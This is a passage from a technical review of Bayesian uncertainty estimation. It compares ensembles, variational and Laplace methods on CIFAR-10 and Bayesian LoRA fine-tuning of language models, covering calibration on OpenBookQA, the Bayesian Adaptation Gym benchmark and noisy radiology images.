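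The single network was hard to beat at finding its own mistakes on familiar images. In another test, where the methods chose which CIFAR-10 images to label next, a variational last layer came close to the ensembles while using only one network. But most of the ensembles' advantage came from their better predictions, since they did well even when the next images were chosen at random. Hofman and colleagues also found that the methods' rankings changed considerably between datasets.

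### Fine-tuned language models

A Gaussian over all the weights of a large language model would be far too big to compute, so researchers apply Bayesian methods to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each chosen one. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian over these thin matrices after fine-tuning, while variational versions learn one during fine-tuning.

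Researchers usually test such probabilistic methods by fine-tuning a model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and then testing it on other subjects. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which proposes one of these methods, reports an accuracy of 81.6% and a calibration error of 5.7% on OpenBookQA, compared with 37.5% and 20.4% on engineering questions. On law questions, the negative log-likelihood was 1.42, slightly worse than the 1.39 the model would have scored by assigning equal probability to four answers.

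Small differences in such results mean little. The same comparison lists 41.2% accuracy on engineering for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.4% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling only divides the logits by one number, which can't change any answer, so the difference must come from variation between runs.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, argue that this test is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, because the scores depend mostly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. They compared Bayesian methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA itself, temperature scaling was competitive with two recent Bayesian methods at every model size. On another dataset, the Bayesian methods helped when the training set was small, but the results of all the methods became more similar as it grew.

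Laplace-LoRA's results were inconsistent across datasets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. It also did worse than the other Bayesian methods when the model chose its own training examples, ten at a time. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

In their most relevant test, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about radiology images, then added random noise to the test images with a standard deviation of up to 128, half the full brightness range. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinarily fine-tuned models still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong, meaning they were confident in their mistakes. The variational methods and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain.

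Temperature scaling was competitive here too, but a temperature above 1 raises the entropy on clean scans as well. The comparison covered only wrong answers on noisy scans, so it doesn't show which methods could distinguish noisy scans from clean ones.
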